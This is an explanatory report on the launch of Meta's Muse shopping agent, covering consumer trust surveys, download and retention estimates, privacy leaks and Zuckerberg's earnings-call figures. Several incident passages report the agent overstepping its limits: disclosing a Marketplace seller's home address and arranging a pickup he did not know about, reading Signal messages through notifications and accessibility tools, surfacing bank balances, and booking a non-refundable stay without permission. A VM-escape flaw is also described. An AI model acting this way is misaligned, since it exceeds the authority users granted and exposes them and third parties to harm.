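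At least part of the survey was about fashion and beauty, and more than half of the respondents had never used AI to shop for either, so many were judging something they hadn't tried. Someone who enjoys choosing clothes might still be happy to let an agent reorder toilet paper. Sataua gave the percentages without a sample size or date, so they are only a rough guide, though Gartner's January survey of US consumers had similar results.

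Consumers were more open to AI at the earlier stages of shopping, and their reluctance seems to have been about letting it choose and pay. Traffic from AI assistants to retail websites rose 693% in the 2025 holiday season, according to a Reuters report that Sataua cited.

Meta's reputation was another obstacle. Chain Store Age published a survey that asked people which companies on a list of well-known brands they trusted least with their data. Meta came first with 56%, ahead of X with 45% and TikTok with 44%. Google and Amazon, which also collect a lot of personal data, had less than half Meta's share.

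This distrust was not new. In a 2021 survey, 40% of people did not trust Facebook at all with their data, according to MacRumors' *More Users Trust Amazon and Google to Handle Their Personal User Data* (2021). The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that distrust had grown. Sataua also mentioned the record $5 billion penalty that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, imposed on the company in 2019.

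Meta's recent settlement with the states was over harm to children, so it gave people little new reason to worry about their email or bank details, though it may have hurt Meta's reputation in general. TechCrunch had suggested that the settlement made people warier of giving Meta their data. News From The States reported that 47 states had joined the lawsuit and put the settlement at $17.1 billion, slightly less than TechCrunch's figure.

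### What the first testers found

PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a launch-week test of Muse. The tester asked it to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a table through Resy, a restaurant reservation service. None of the three transactions went through.

Most of the trouble came before Muse could start. To see past orders, it needed the tester's Amazon login, which the tester had to share through a secure link. Gmail and Google Calendar each required a separate authorisation. Muse then tried to pay through Link, but the checkout failed. The tester reordered the toilet paper directly on Amazon in less than 30 seconds.

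PYMNTS blamed the setup rather than the AI's reasoning. The setup matters for trust because new users had to give Muse sensitive access before seeing it do anything useful. But three attempts are too few to estimate how often Muse failed, and Meta could fix a broken checkout more easily than it could change its reputation.

A tester at The Verge, a technology news site, had better results. Shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, according to the summary in AInauten's *Meta's Muse AI works and creeps me out*. "Shopping" can mean anything from finding a product to paying for it, so this may not contradict the PYMNTS test. The Verge's tester was instead uneasy that Muse had gathered far more personal information on its own than expected.

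In a more alarming case later in September, a user named Matt Robb asked Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for second-hand sales. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, according to screenshots that Sood (2026) described in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming.

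Meta said it was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had already authorised these steps. If Robb had, Meta's approval system worked as designed but failed to make the consequences clear, which is close to what Kantra had worried about at launch.

### Concerns inside Meta and the first leaks

Some Meta staff had doubts about Muse before the launch. Renascence's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent in US for Emails, Payments* (2026), citing Arab News, reported internal concerns that Muse had at times mismanaged its access to sensitive data. PYMNTS also wrote that Meta launched Muse despite such concerns. Neither account describes a specific failure.

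*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) described a flaw in Muse that could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. The flaw allowed a virtual machine escape, in which a program breaks out of the sealed-off machine that is supposed to contain it. Meta fixed it before the public could use Muse, but Muse had come close to launching with a serious hole in the containment that Meta was about to advertise.

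Meta's public case for trusting Muse was Sheasha's launch-day technical account of how the company isolated and supervised the agent. Some later problems, however, had little to do with isolation. For example, according to Pearl (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, Reuters reported on 22 September that Meta had tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge" who made phone calls. A user might be comfortable with software knowing about a medical appointment but not with a contractor phoning the clinic.

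People who had never signed up also had reason to worry. Krištopaitytė (2026) pointed out in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory can hold details about a user's friends, family and contacts. A friend whose messages are in a user's inbox can't choose whether the user connects that inbox to Muse.

The clearest leak became public on 20 October. Researchers at Claroc, a cybersecurity firm, found more than 6,800 links to pages that Muse users had shared, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*. When a user shared a chat, Muse created a web address containing the chat's title and a random string of characters. The string was hard to guess, which made the page seem private, but once someone opened the link, the full address could end up in a searchable database of visited web addresses. The researchers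 found the links with a single query of one such database.

The pages included loan applications, bank transactions and corporate revenue documents, so at least some users had trusted Muse with their finances. Meta told Ars Technica, which had reported the findings, that it had shut off the sharing feature. Even if every link had come from a different person, the leak would have affected fewer than one in a thousand of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by then.

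### Signal messages and bank balances

On 18 November Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. It reported that Muse had sent employees messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added that "your Capital One balance is $2722.58" and gave a second balance at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances were someone else's.

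Muse reminded another employee to answer a sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though the employee had not knowingly given it access to Signal. Reuters then worked with Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to test whether Muse could read such messages. It could on an Android phone and a Mac, but not on an iPhone.

Muse did this without breaking Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between devices. On Android, Muse read the text from the phone's notifications. On the Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools, which are meant to help people with disabilities use a computer. Both methods relied on permissions the testers had granted while setting up Muse, not on Meta's tool for connecting accounts. A user could therefore decide not to connect Signal and still give Muse a way to read their Signal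 messages.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly granted. But an employee had found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Meta disputed this, telling Fortune that Android users had to opt in (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). It also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one. Both accounts could be true if the employee had a test version, or if people agreed to notification access during setup without realising how much it covered.

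The bank balances are harder to explain. Roberts said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, false information that an AI model makes up, and that Meta had already addressed them. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's AI team had told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts pushed Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. The invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

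Ma wrote that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other users. Meta could settle this by checking whether the same amounts appeared in other users' data. An invented balance would be much less serious than a leaked one, but still a problem for a product that people are supposed to trust with their money.

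One employee also reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the report is accurate, the approval step that Meta had presented as the main safeguard on spending failed at least once. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

Other companies had also begun to restrict agents. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents access customers' accounts and act on customers' behalf, Ma reported. Some people who were willing to trust Muse with a bank account therefore couldn't fully do so. Apple gave Mac users more control over agents' access to data after a columnist for Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats.

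### Montana's investigation

Austin Knudsen, Montana's attorney general, announced on 23 November that he was leading an investigation by several states into whether Meta had failed to keep Muse safe and secure. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Knudsen's office had sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can come before a lawsuit. The announcement did not name the other states.

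The demand covers how Meta uses data from Muse users, whether minors use Muse and how well Meta checks ages. It also covers any profile that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". Krištopaitytė had raised this concern about non-users in October. Meta had 30 days to respond, so its answer was not yet due in early December. The investigation relies partly on the press reports about bank balances, and opening it does not establish that the leaks happened.

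### How low trust and fast adoption can both be true

The surveys and the adoption figures conflict less than they seem to. In the most favourable of Gartner's results, 11% of people would let AI make purchase decisions. If that holds for the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, about 30 million of them would be willing. Meta counted 10 million accounts in October, a third of that number, so Muse could have grown as fast as it did without persuading any sceptics.

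Surveys of this kind sample consumers in general, whereas Muse's users chose to install it. A survey by Cloaked, a company that sells privacy tools, suggests how much the two groups can differ. PPC Land reported that only 18% of Americans trusted AI with their data, but 67% of Meta AI users were comfortable with AI handling theirs, the highest share for any AI platform in the survey. The survey was about Meta's chatbot and came before Muse, which needs much deeper access. It also doesn't establish whether comfortable people choose Meta AI or whether using it makes them comfortable.

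Only 36% of Meta AI users were confident that AI platforms could protect their personal data, according to ContentGrip's *Meta AI is the most trusted AI platform for personal data*. If this figure comes from the same survey as the one on comfort, as it probably does, at least 31% of Meta AI users were comfortable with AI handling their data without being confident that it was safe. They may have thought that the convenience was worth the risk, or that companies already had their data.

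Others may not have thought much about the access they were giving Muse. Pew Research Center found in an older survey that 56% of Americans frequently clicked "agree" without reading a privacy policy, and 69% saw these policies as something to get past. People who set up Muse this way would have granted access without deciding to trust Meta.

Installing Muse also requires much less trust than using it fully. Someone who asks it for dinner ideas but gives it no access to email or money still counts as a download and an account. Other users may connect a calendar but not a bank. Similarly, far more of the Vogue Business respondents would withhold their card details than their location.

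People can also trust the company that handles a payment more than the agent that requests it. PayPal was the most trusted company in Chain Store Age's survey, at 45%, and it had agreed to work with Muse. A shopper might let Muse find a stroller and rely on PayPal to protect their card.

Each explanation predicts something different about Muse's users.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
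| Muse attracted the minority who already trusted AI | Users trusted AI more than other adults did before they installed Muse, and many connected sensitive accounts |
| People tried Muse without relying on it | Many accounts have few or no connected services |
| People shared some data and withheld the rest | Many users connected email or a calendar, but few connected a bank or a payment method |
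| People gave access despite their distrust | Users connected sensitive accounts while still reporting low trust |

Meta could test the second and third explanations by publishing the share of accounts connected to each type of service. Testing the other two would require a survey that measures both trust and use of Muse in the same people, ideally starting before they install it. None of the surveys above did this. Different explanations may be true for different users.

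### Whether the privacy reports slowed adoption

The available figures cannot show whether the privacy reports put people off. The news about shared links came out a day before Meta announced that Muse had passed 10 million accounts, too late to have had much effect on that total. Reuters's November investigation still gave Muse's downloads as "more than 10 million", so it doesn't show whether growth had continued or slowed since October.

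On 26 November, 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* gave the first totals after the Reuters investigation, an estimated 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts. If the account figure was current, Muse's growth had slowed sharply, from 10 million accounts in its first six weeks to about 1.2 million in the next five.

But the station named no source or date for either estimate. Downloads had passed 10 million by late October, so they would have grown by up to 4 million while accounts grew by 1.2 million. A gap that large suggests that the account figure was older or that the two totals covered different things, although some people do install an app and never set it up. Even a real slowdown could have started well before 18 November, since new apps often grow more slowly after their first weeks.

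Total downloads kept rising into December, but they don't reflect people who stopped using Muse. Muse had also launched in the UK by then, which could have hidden a decline in the United States. A better test would compare US downloads, daily active users and disconnected accounts in the weeks before and after each report. Disconnected accounts would be especially useful, because a worried user might keep the app but remove its access to email or payments.

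## Ten million US downloads in 40 days, and what drove them

People installed Muse faster in October than in September. Sensor Tower estimated that it passed 5 million downloads by the end of September and 10 million in the United States less than three weeks later. Meta was promoting Muse heavily at the time, so some people may have installed it mainly because they kept seeing ads for it. Estimates of how many people returned to the app a week or two later are a better measure of their interest in it than downloads.

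### From 5 million to 10 million

Muse had passed 5 million downloads in the United States and Canada by 30 September, 22 days after its launch, according to Sensor Tower data that 赵 cited in *推出22天下载突破500万！Muse“火爆”超过当年ChatGPT*. The article gives 8 September as the launch date in both countries, but Meta announced the Canadian release only on 18 September, as Blake (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. That was a few hours after the news that Muse had reached first place in Apple's US store. The 5 million therefore includes at most 12 days of Canadian downloads.

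The French bank BNP Paribas, citing third-party data, put downloads at more than 5.6 million around the start of October, according to 卜's *Meta Muse爆红后遇留存瓶颈*. On 20 October TechCrunch reported Sensor Tower's finding that Muse had passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reported a slightly later estimate of 10.2 million downloads in the United States and 10.9 million worldwide.

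The 10.2 million US downloads over 40 days work out to an average of 255,000 a day, or about 243,000 if the later estimate ran up to 20 October. Daily downloads increased over the period.

| Period | Total at the end, US and Canada | Average downloads a day | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 22 September | 2.8 million | 200,000 | Sensor Tower, in InternetUA |
| 22 to 30 September | 5 million | 275,000 | Sensor Tower, in 赵 |
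| 30 September to about 20 October | 10.9 million | 295,000 | Sensor Tower, in EconoTimes |

If the last count ended on 18 October, the average for the final period was about 330,000. Not much of the increase can have come from Canada, because only about 700,000 of the 10.9 million downloads were from outside the United States.

Most of those 700,000 were probably Canadian, since Meta had not announced Muse anywhere else. That is about 23,000 a day for the month after the Canadian launch. Canada has roughly an eighth as many people as the United States, so at the American rate it would have had about 32,000 a day. Canadians took up Muse somewhat more slowly than Americans, but the difference is too small to suggest that it was popular only in the United States.

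All these totals come from Sensor Tower except BNP Paribas's, which may also come from there. Meta announced on 21 October that its count of accounts had also passed 10 million. Accounts and downloads are different measures, but Meta's count makes a very large error in the download estimate less likely.

### The other apps that grew this fast

Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads within 40 days. 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a Japanese report citing 9to5Mac, adds that Sensor Tower's records begin in October 2015, so the comparison leaves out the first seven years of Apple's App Store. Most of the 11 were games. The exceptions seem to have been the streaming service Disney+ and Threads, which in July 2023 was the last app to do it before Muse.

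The group was about twice as large at the earlier milestone. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, cited a Yahoo Finance report that only 23 apps had ever passed 5 million downloads in their first 22 days. 赵 named several that had been faster than Muse over that period: Disney+, HBO Max, Threads, Candy Crush, Pokémon Go and Fortnite. (The Candy Crush entry must be one of the sequels if it comes from the same records, because the original game came out in 2012.)

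Muse took 22 days to reach its first 5 million US downloads, about 227,000 a day, and 18 days to reach the next 5 million, about 278,000 a day. Its daily downloads rose at a stage when those of many new apps fall, which is more unusual than the total.

Disney+ had a large potential audience at launch from Disney's films, and Threads had one from Instagram. Muse had no similar audience because few consumers had used an AI agent before, but Meta could advertise it to the same people it had sent to Threads.

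### Against ChatGPT, Grok and Claude

Muse had far more downloads than the main AI chatbots had at the same point after launch, at least in the United States. The table gives Sensor Tower's estimates for Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, as 男子ハック and 赵 reported them.

| App | US downloads in the first 40 days | Days to reach 5 million downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Over 10 million | 22 |
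| ChatGPT | 3.7 million | 56 |
| Grok | 0.5 million | 103 |
| Claude | 0.2 million | 492 |

ChatGPT had about 15 million downloads worldwide in its first 40 days, well above Muse's 10.9 million. ChatGPT therefore passed 5 million worldwide much sooner than the 56 days given in the table, so that figure can't be for worldwide downloads. It is probably for the United States, or for the United States and Canada together.

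Neither a worldwide nor a US comparison is quite fair. The worldwide count favours ChatGPT because OpenAI released its app in many countries within weeks, while Meta limited Muse to two. The US count avoids that problem but still compares apps released in different years and circumstances.

Many Americans were already using ChatGPT on the web when its app came out in May 2023. Claude was also on the web before it had an app, and people could use Grok inside X before it had its own. 赵 offers another explanation for the ChatGPT app's slower growth, that the public was still getting to know this kind of product when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. But that was the website's launch, and ChatGPT was famous by the time the app came out, which should have helped its downloads.

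ChatGPT had no Android app at first, so a rough adjustment is to compare iPhone downloads alone. Muse would still have beaten ChatGPT's total of about 3.7 million if at least 36% of its own 10.2 million US downloads were on iPhones. Its iPhone share was probably higher than that, because Muse did much better at first in Apple's store than in Google's. Muse's US lead over ChatGPT is therefore likely to be real, though much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

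CNBC's report of 21 September that Muse had beaten ChatGPT in early downloads also depends on which countries are counted. Over 11 days, about the period behind that report, ChatGPT would have had about 1 million US downloads at its 40-day average, against 2.5 million for Muse. Worldwide, the same calculation gives ChatGPT about 4.1 million, though the true number was probably lower because OpenAI started in the United States and added other countries over the following weeks. CNBC's claim thus holds for the United States, and an 11-day comparison that puts ChatGPT ahead is most likely a worldwide one.

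Begeek's *Meta Muse démarre mieux que ChatGPT sur mobile* (2026) made a similar point two days after CNBC. It reported that Muse had more downloads and daily users than ChatGPT over a comparable period in North America, but warned that the two apps had launched under different geographical conditions. A count of daily app users would also leave out people who use ChatGPT on the web.

An app's first 40 days are also a poor guide to its later growth. Grok averaged about 12,500 US downloads a day over that period. If the 5 million downloads it reached in 103 days were also in the US, it averaged more than 70,000 a day over the next nine weeks.

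### Advertising and Meta's own apps

Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending from October 1 to about October 20, up from 23% in September. 男子ハック specified that these are shares of US spending, and EconoTimes pointed out that they don't establish a dollar amount. If Meta's total advertising budget also rose in October, spending on Muse grew by more than the percentages suggest.

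Part of the increase is due to Muse being available on only 23 of September's 30 days. If Meta spent evenly through September and did not advertise Muse before the launch, Muse's share during those 23 days was about 30%, and the rise to 39% is about half as large as it looks.

Meta also advertised Muse on its own services, which required no payment but used space it could have sold to other companies. From 14 to 27 September, Muse received 50% of Meta's "daily house impressions" (showings of ads for Meta's own products), according to Sensor Tower data in 赵. It is unclear whether the spending shares include a value for these ads or only what Meta paid to others.

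Meta says about 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day, though most of them live in countries where Muse was not available. Still, Meta's apps reach a large majority of American adults, and few companies could advertise a new product to so many people so often.

Sensor Tower's rankings of advertised brands are harder to reconcile. Muse was among the top 15 US brands by ad impressions in the second half of September, according to 赵, but EconoTimes reported that it rose from 73rd in September to 21st in October. The 73rd place may be so much lower because it covers all of September, including the week before the launch. Sensor Tower may also have counted house ads in one ranking and not in the other. If both rankings counted the same ads, Meta was advertising Muse in the US at least as heavily in late September as in October.

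Muse's daily downloads rose at about the time the fortnight of heavy house advertising began, from an average of about 150,000 in the first six days to nearly 240,000 in the next eight. Muse reached first place in Apple's chart in the middle of that fortnight. This timing makes advertising a more plausible reason for its late rise to first place than the launch coverage alone suggested, although the press was also paying more attention to Muse by then.

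The evidence for October is weaker. Muse's estimated share of ad spending rose from 30% to 39%, an increase of about 30%, while daily downloads rose by only 7% to 20% from the last week of September. Later ads often bring in fewer people than the first ones because the people who were easily persuaded have already installed the app. Meta may have had to advertise more just to keep downloads near their September level.

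BNP Paribas gave most of the credit to Meta's existing audience. According to 卜, the bank's analyst Nick Jones argued that a new AI company has to build an audience from nothing, while Meta could promote Muse on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and so pay much less for each new user.

But Meta had the same audience when it launched the Meta AI app in 2025, and that app had fewer downloads in its first six days than Muse did. Either Meta promoted Muse much harder, or people were more interested in it. There is no comparable estimate of advertising for the Meta AI app to show which.

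赵 emphasised the product. Earlier agents had mostly attracted developers and businesses, while Muse had a simple interface and a cartoon-like character that users could customise. Muse also faced little competition at first from its largest rival, OpenAI, which launched its own agents, called Dots, at the end of September but aimed them mainly at businesses and planned to offer them to consumers later. However, Blake described Muse as essentially Meta's version of Grok Bot, a competing agent from SpaceX's AI business.

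Meta could separate these causes better than anyone outside the company, because advertisers can usually tell which installs followed a tap on an ad and which came from people who searched for the app by name. Without that breakdown, advertising seems to account for a large part of the speed of adoption, and probably for most of the difference from rivals that never had such a campaign.

### How many new users came back

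Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of new US users of Muse returned seven days after installing it and 23% after 14 days, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These rates suggest that advertising hadn't persuaded many people to install an app they didn't want, since most of those people would have dropped it quickly.

The table follows 100 new users of Muse and 100 typical new users of its rivals.

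| | Muse | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 100 | 100 |
| Used it on day 7 | 30 | 19 |
| Used it on day 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Day-14 users as a share of day-7 users | 77% | 84% |

Muse had 11 more users left than its rivals after one week, but only seven more after two. It lost seven of its 30 remaining users in the second week, while the rivals lost three of 19. (A few of the users counted on day 14 may have skipped day 7, so the last row only approximates the share that stayed.) Rounding in the published percentages could explain the difference only in the most extreme case, though errors in the estimates themselves could be larger than the rounding errors.

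If both groups kept shrinking at these weekly rates, Muse's lead would disappear about six weeks after installation. This is only an illustration, because people are usually less likely to leave an app after a month of use than after a week.

The faster loss may also have a fairly harmless explanation. Rivals had lost 81 of every 100 new users by day 7, so the 19 who were left probably included few casual users. Muse kept more people through the first week, and some of them may have been casual users who left a little later. Others may have wanted Muse for just one job, such as selling a car, and stopped using it once that was done.

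More seriously, the published averages for rivals combine three apps, so they don't establish that Muse did better than ChatGPT, its largest competitor. If Claude and Grok each kept 13.5% of new users after seven days, ChatGPT could have kept 30%, the same as Muse, and the average would still be 19%.

It is also unclear when the rivals' new users joined. If Sensor Tower measured them in the autumn of 2026, it was comparing Muse's first users with people who had waited more than three years to install ChatGPT, and a product's first users tend to be more enthusiastic. A comparison with ChatGPT's first app users in 2023 would avoid this problem, but those users could also go back to using ChatGPT on its website.

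Muse's design may raise or lower its measured retention. Each notification gives users a reason to open the app, but someone who installs the app and then continues in WhatsApp may look as if they had left.

Hutchinson took Muse's 3 million weekly users, a figure from The Information, as a sign that it was keeping people's interest as well as attracting it. The figure couldn't show much about retention at that point, because Muse was gaining about 1.9 million downloads a week in late September, and well over half of those weekly users could have just installed it.

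### From downloads to daily users

Daily active users also rose quickly. Outside estimates put them at about 600,000 in September, and the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 said in a 25 September headline that Muse was still short of a million. By 16 October, Sensor Tower's estimate was 2.5 million, according to EconoTimes, which did not specify a country. At the October pace, Muse had about 9.7 million downloads by then, or roughly four for each daily user.

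Muse's 2.5 million daily users were about 330,000, or 15%, more than a week earlier. In the same week, people downloaded Muse about 2.1 million times, which raised total downloads by 28%. Muse therefore gained a net of only about 16 daily users for every 100 new downloads, because many earlier users had stopped using it or were using it less often.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people kept using Muse beyond two weeks, which Sensor Tower's published retention figures don't cover. If half of those who had installed Muse in the previous seven days used it on 16 October, that would be about 1.05 million people. Going by the retention estimates, about 26% of the 2 million who had installed it the week before that would also have used it, adding another 0.5 million.

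The remaining 0.9 million or so would have to come from the 5.6 million who had installed Muse more than two weeks earlier, or about one in six of them. That share would be about 20% if 40% of the newest users were active instead of half, and about 13% if 60% were. If about one in six people still used Muse on a given day two to five weeks after installing it, the app had kept a real audience, though one much smaller than its number of downloads.

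BNP Paribas was more doubtful. Jones found that the rate at which people opened Muse had stabilised but was still lower than for Google, ChatGPT, Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and concluded that it had not yet become part of users' daily routine. This doesn't contradict Sensor Tower's retention figures, which compared new users of each app. Jones seems to have compared all users, and most people who use WhatsApp or ChatGPT have had years to form the habit. Muse's new users could therefore return more often than ChatGPT's new users and still open the app less often than the average ChatGPT user.

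App opens are also a somewhat unfair measure of an agent that can work while the app is closed. Matt Robb, the Facebook Marketplace seller, had let Muse answer Marketplace messages without asking him each time, EconoTimes reported. (David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review had found no breach of its privacy controls.) But Muse had been out for less than a month when BNP Paribas published its note, and probably few people had let it act so freely by then.

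### What happened to Threads

The closest precedent for Muse is Threads, another new Meta app that passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days with help from Meta's existing audience. More than 100 million people worldwide signed up for Threads in its first five days in July 2023. By the end of that month, Zuckerberg had told employees that more than half of those people had stopped using it.

Threads gained most of its early users within days, and many of them had only wanted to look around. Once the rush of newcomers ended, the number of daily users dropped sharply, a fall that had not been foreseeable from download figures.

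Muse had not yet faced that test in mid-October, because its downloads were still increasing. On the assumptions above, about two-fifths of its daily users had installed it within the past week. If downloads had suddenly halved, Muse would have lost about half a million daily users within a week, a fifth of the total, even if earlier users had behaved as before. Muse grew more gradually than Threads, though, so a fall of more than half in a single month would be surprising.

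Threads later recovered. Meta kept promoting it on Instagram and added features that early users had wanted, such as a web version. In October 2023 Zuckerberg put its monthly users at just under 100 million, and by December 2024 Meta was reporting more than 100 million daily users. Use of Muse could therefore also recover from a sharp fall, as long as Meta kept funding it.

Not every popular app gets that time. 卜 pointed to OpenAI's video app Sora, which also became popular very quickly, though it had fewer early US downloads than Muse. OpenAI later moved Sora's features into ChatGPT and stopped running it as a separate app.

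## Meta's own figures in October: accounts, daily use and revenue plans

Until 21 October 2026, almost all public information about the use of Muse came from outside estimates or leaks. That day, on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. He also said shopping was the most common use and explained how Meta expected to make money from Muse.

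News reports differ on what some of these numbers refer to. Two reports are especially close to Zuckerberg's own words. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) contains a slightly shortened, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the prepared remarks, and Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) quotes parts of the call in English.

### Ten million accounts and ten million downloads

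Muse gained its 10 million accounts in a month and a half, and growth remained strong, according to *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, a Reuters story carried by Global News. The call took place 43 days after the launch, so an average of about 233,000 people had set up Muse each day.

*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, wrongly dates Muse's launch to August. Axios covered the announcement on 8 September, and Osmonbekov gives the same date. Assuming a mid-August launch would lower the calculated average growth to about 150,000 accounts a day.

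Some reports treated the account figure as a download figure, though the two are different counts. According to the summary of *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case* (Hutchinson, 2026), Zuckerberg promoted Muse's "download numbers". *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, said that Meta's figure confirmed Sensor Tower's estimate from earlier that week. Sensor Tower had estimated 10.9 million downloads, nearly all in the same two countries.

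The download and account totals can still be close, because people who use Muse only in WhatsApp or on the web offset those who install the app and never set it up. If 20% of the 10.9 million downloads never led to an account, the app would have produced about 8.7 million accounts, and another 1.3 million people would have set up Muse elsewhere. If only 5% never led to an account, the app alone would have produced more than 10 million. Meta gave no breakdown, so the number of people who used Muse without the app is unknown.

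### A quarter of accounts on any given day

Osmonbekov and Сизов both wrote that a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily. In the Chinese translation, about 25% used it on any given day, which is a weaker claim. It could mean that the same 2.5 million people used Muse every day and the other 7.5 million had stopped, or that all 10 million used it once or twice a week. The actual pattern was probably somewhere between these, and a count of weekly users would have narrowed it down.

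A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million, which approximately matches Meta's figures to Sensor Tower's estimate of daily active users for 16 October. "About 25%" of "more than 10 million" could mean roughly 2.3 million to 3 million people. Sensor Tower's estimate had also been rising by about 330,000 a week, which would have taken it to about 2.7 million by the day of the call. Sensor Tower relies on a panel and models while Meta has its own records, so their agreement is good evidence that between 2 and 3 million people used Muse on a typical day in mid-October.

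The match between Sensor Tower's estimate and Meta's figure is weaker evidence that Sensor Tower's method is accurate, because Sensor Tower may have counted only people who opened the app. If 400,000 of the 2.5 million daily users Meta reported used only WhatsApp or the web, 2.1 million would have used the app, and Sensor Tower's estimate would have been about a fifth too high.

Meta's definition of use is also unclear. In internal data that The Information saw around the start of October, roughly a quarter of weekly users gave Muse no prompt that week, though they may have approved a step in an older task or read a notification. If the same proportion applies to Meta's daily users, about 1.9 million people a day were giving Muse instructions.

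Zuckerberg also compared Muse with Threads, calling Muse's result "more than twice the level that Threads started at". The comparison is probably about retention, as it is in the Chinese translation, since Threads lost over half of its early users within weeks. Osmonbekov put the quotation directly after the figure of 10 million users, which makes it seem to be about sign-ups. It can't be, because more than 100 million people joined Threads in its first five days.

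The English quotation also compares Muse with other AI apps, with the qualification "we believe". Sensor Tower's estimates also put Muse ahead of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but by less, with retention about 1.6 times their average after seven days and 1.4 times after 14. Meta's comparison with Threads is more reliable than its comparison with rivals, because it has exact records for Threads but has to estimate its rivals' retention.

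Early users' retention improved the longer they had used Muse, according to the translated remarks. This happens with many apps, because people who dislike a product leave first and those who remain are more likely to stay. Zuckerberg also credited Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model, with increasing use and retention. Meta had introduced the model only on 12 October, so it had at most nine days of data on the effect, unless it had tested the model on users earlier.

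### How many people shopped, and what they spent

Zuckerberg's statement about purchases caused the most confusion. It included two figures, "more than a quarter" and an average above $200, which reports applied to different groups. Post Today's *Meta ปลื้มยอดใช้งาน Muse ทะลุ 10 ล้าน* (2026), a Thai report, says that more than one in four users shop with Muse. Сизов instead applied the fraction to people who had already bought something.

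| Report | Who "more than a quarter" refers to | What the average refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 东方财富网 | Muse users who do something related to shopping | All orders |
| Post Today | Muse users who shop with it | All orders |
| Сизов | Engaged users who bought through Muse and whose average purchase was above $200 | Only that group's purchases |
| Osmonbekov | Not mentioned | All purchases |

In Сизов's version, most buyers could have spent less than $200 at a time. The other three reports apply the average to purchases in general, as does 字母榜's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Meta's results. Meta therefore most likely meant that more than a quarter of users shopped with Muse and that the average order was over $200.

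Сизов's version may still preserve the word "engaged", which the translation lost. A quarter of everyone who had set up Muse would be 2.5 million. If Zuckerberg meant a quarter of regular users, the number would be much smaller. For example, a quarter of the 2.5 million daily users is about 625,000.

Some of these people may not have bought anything. The translation refers to shopping-related activity, which could include comparing prices and then buying in a store.

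The average order value is also a poor guide to the size of a typical order. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, the average includes travel, and flights and hotels cost far more than most household goods. For example, four $50 orders and one $800 flight average $200, four times the typical order.

As another sign of demand, Zuckerberg said Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week because volumes were "above what any of us expected", as Osmonbekov reported. Neither company explained the limits, which may have capped how much Stripe would pay shops before it collected the money from users. According to Stripe, more than a million businesses accept its Link wallet directly, so Muse needs Link's single-use cards only at other shops.

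Zuckerberg did not give the old or new limits, and Stripe declined to comment to Fortune. People bought more than Meta had planned for, but the plan could have been modest. Still, the episode suggests that Muse completed a good number of purchases in the same week that it failed all three of PYMNTS's test errands.

### Bank accounts, email and calendars

Plaid, which links bank accounts to apps, told Meta that its connector was seeing more activity on Muse than it ever had on any other service. Sizov said Muse used the connector to make purchases. If so, Plaid's remark is further evidence that people were shopping through Muse.

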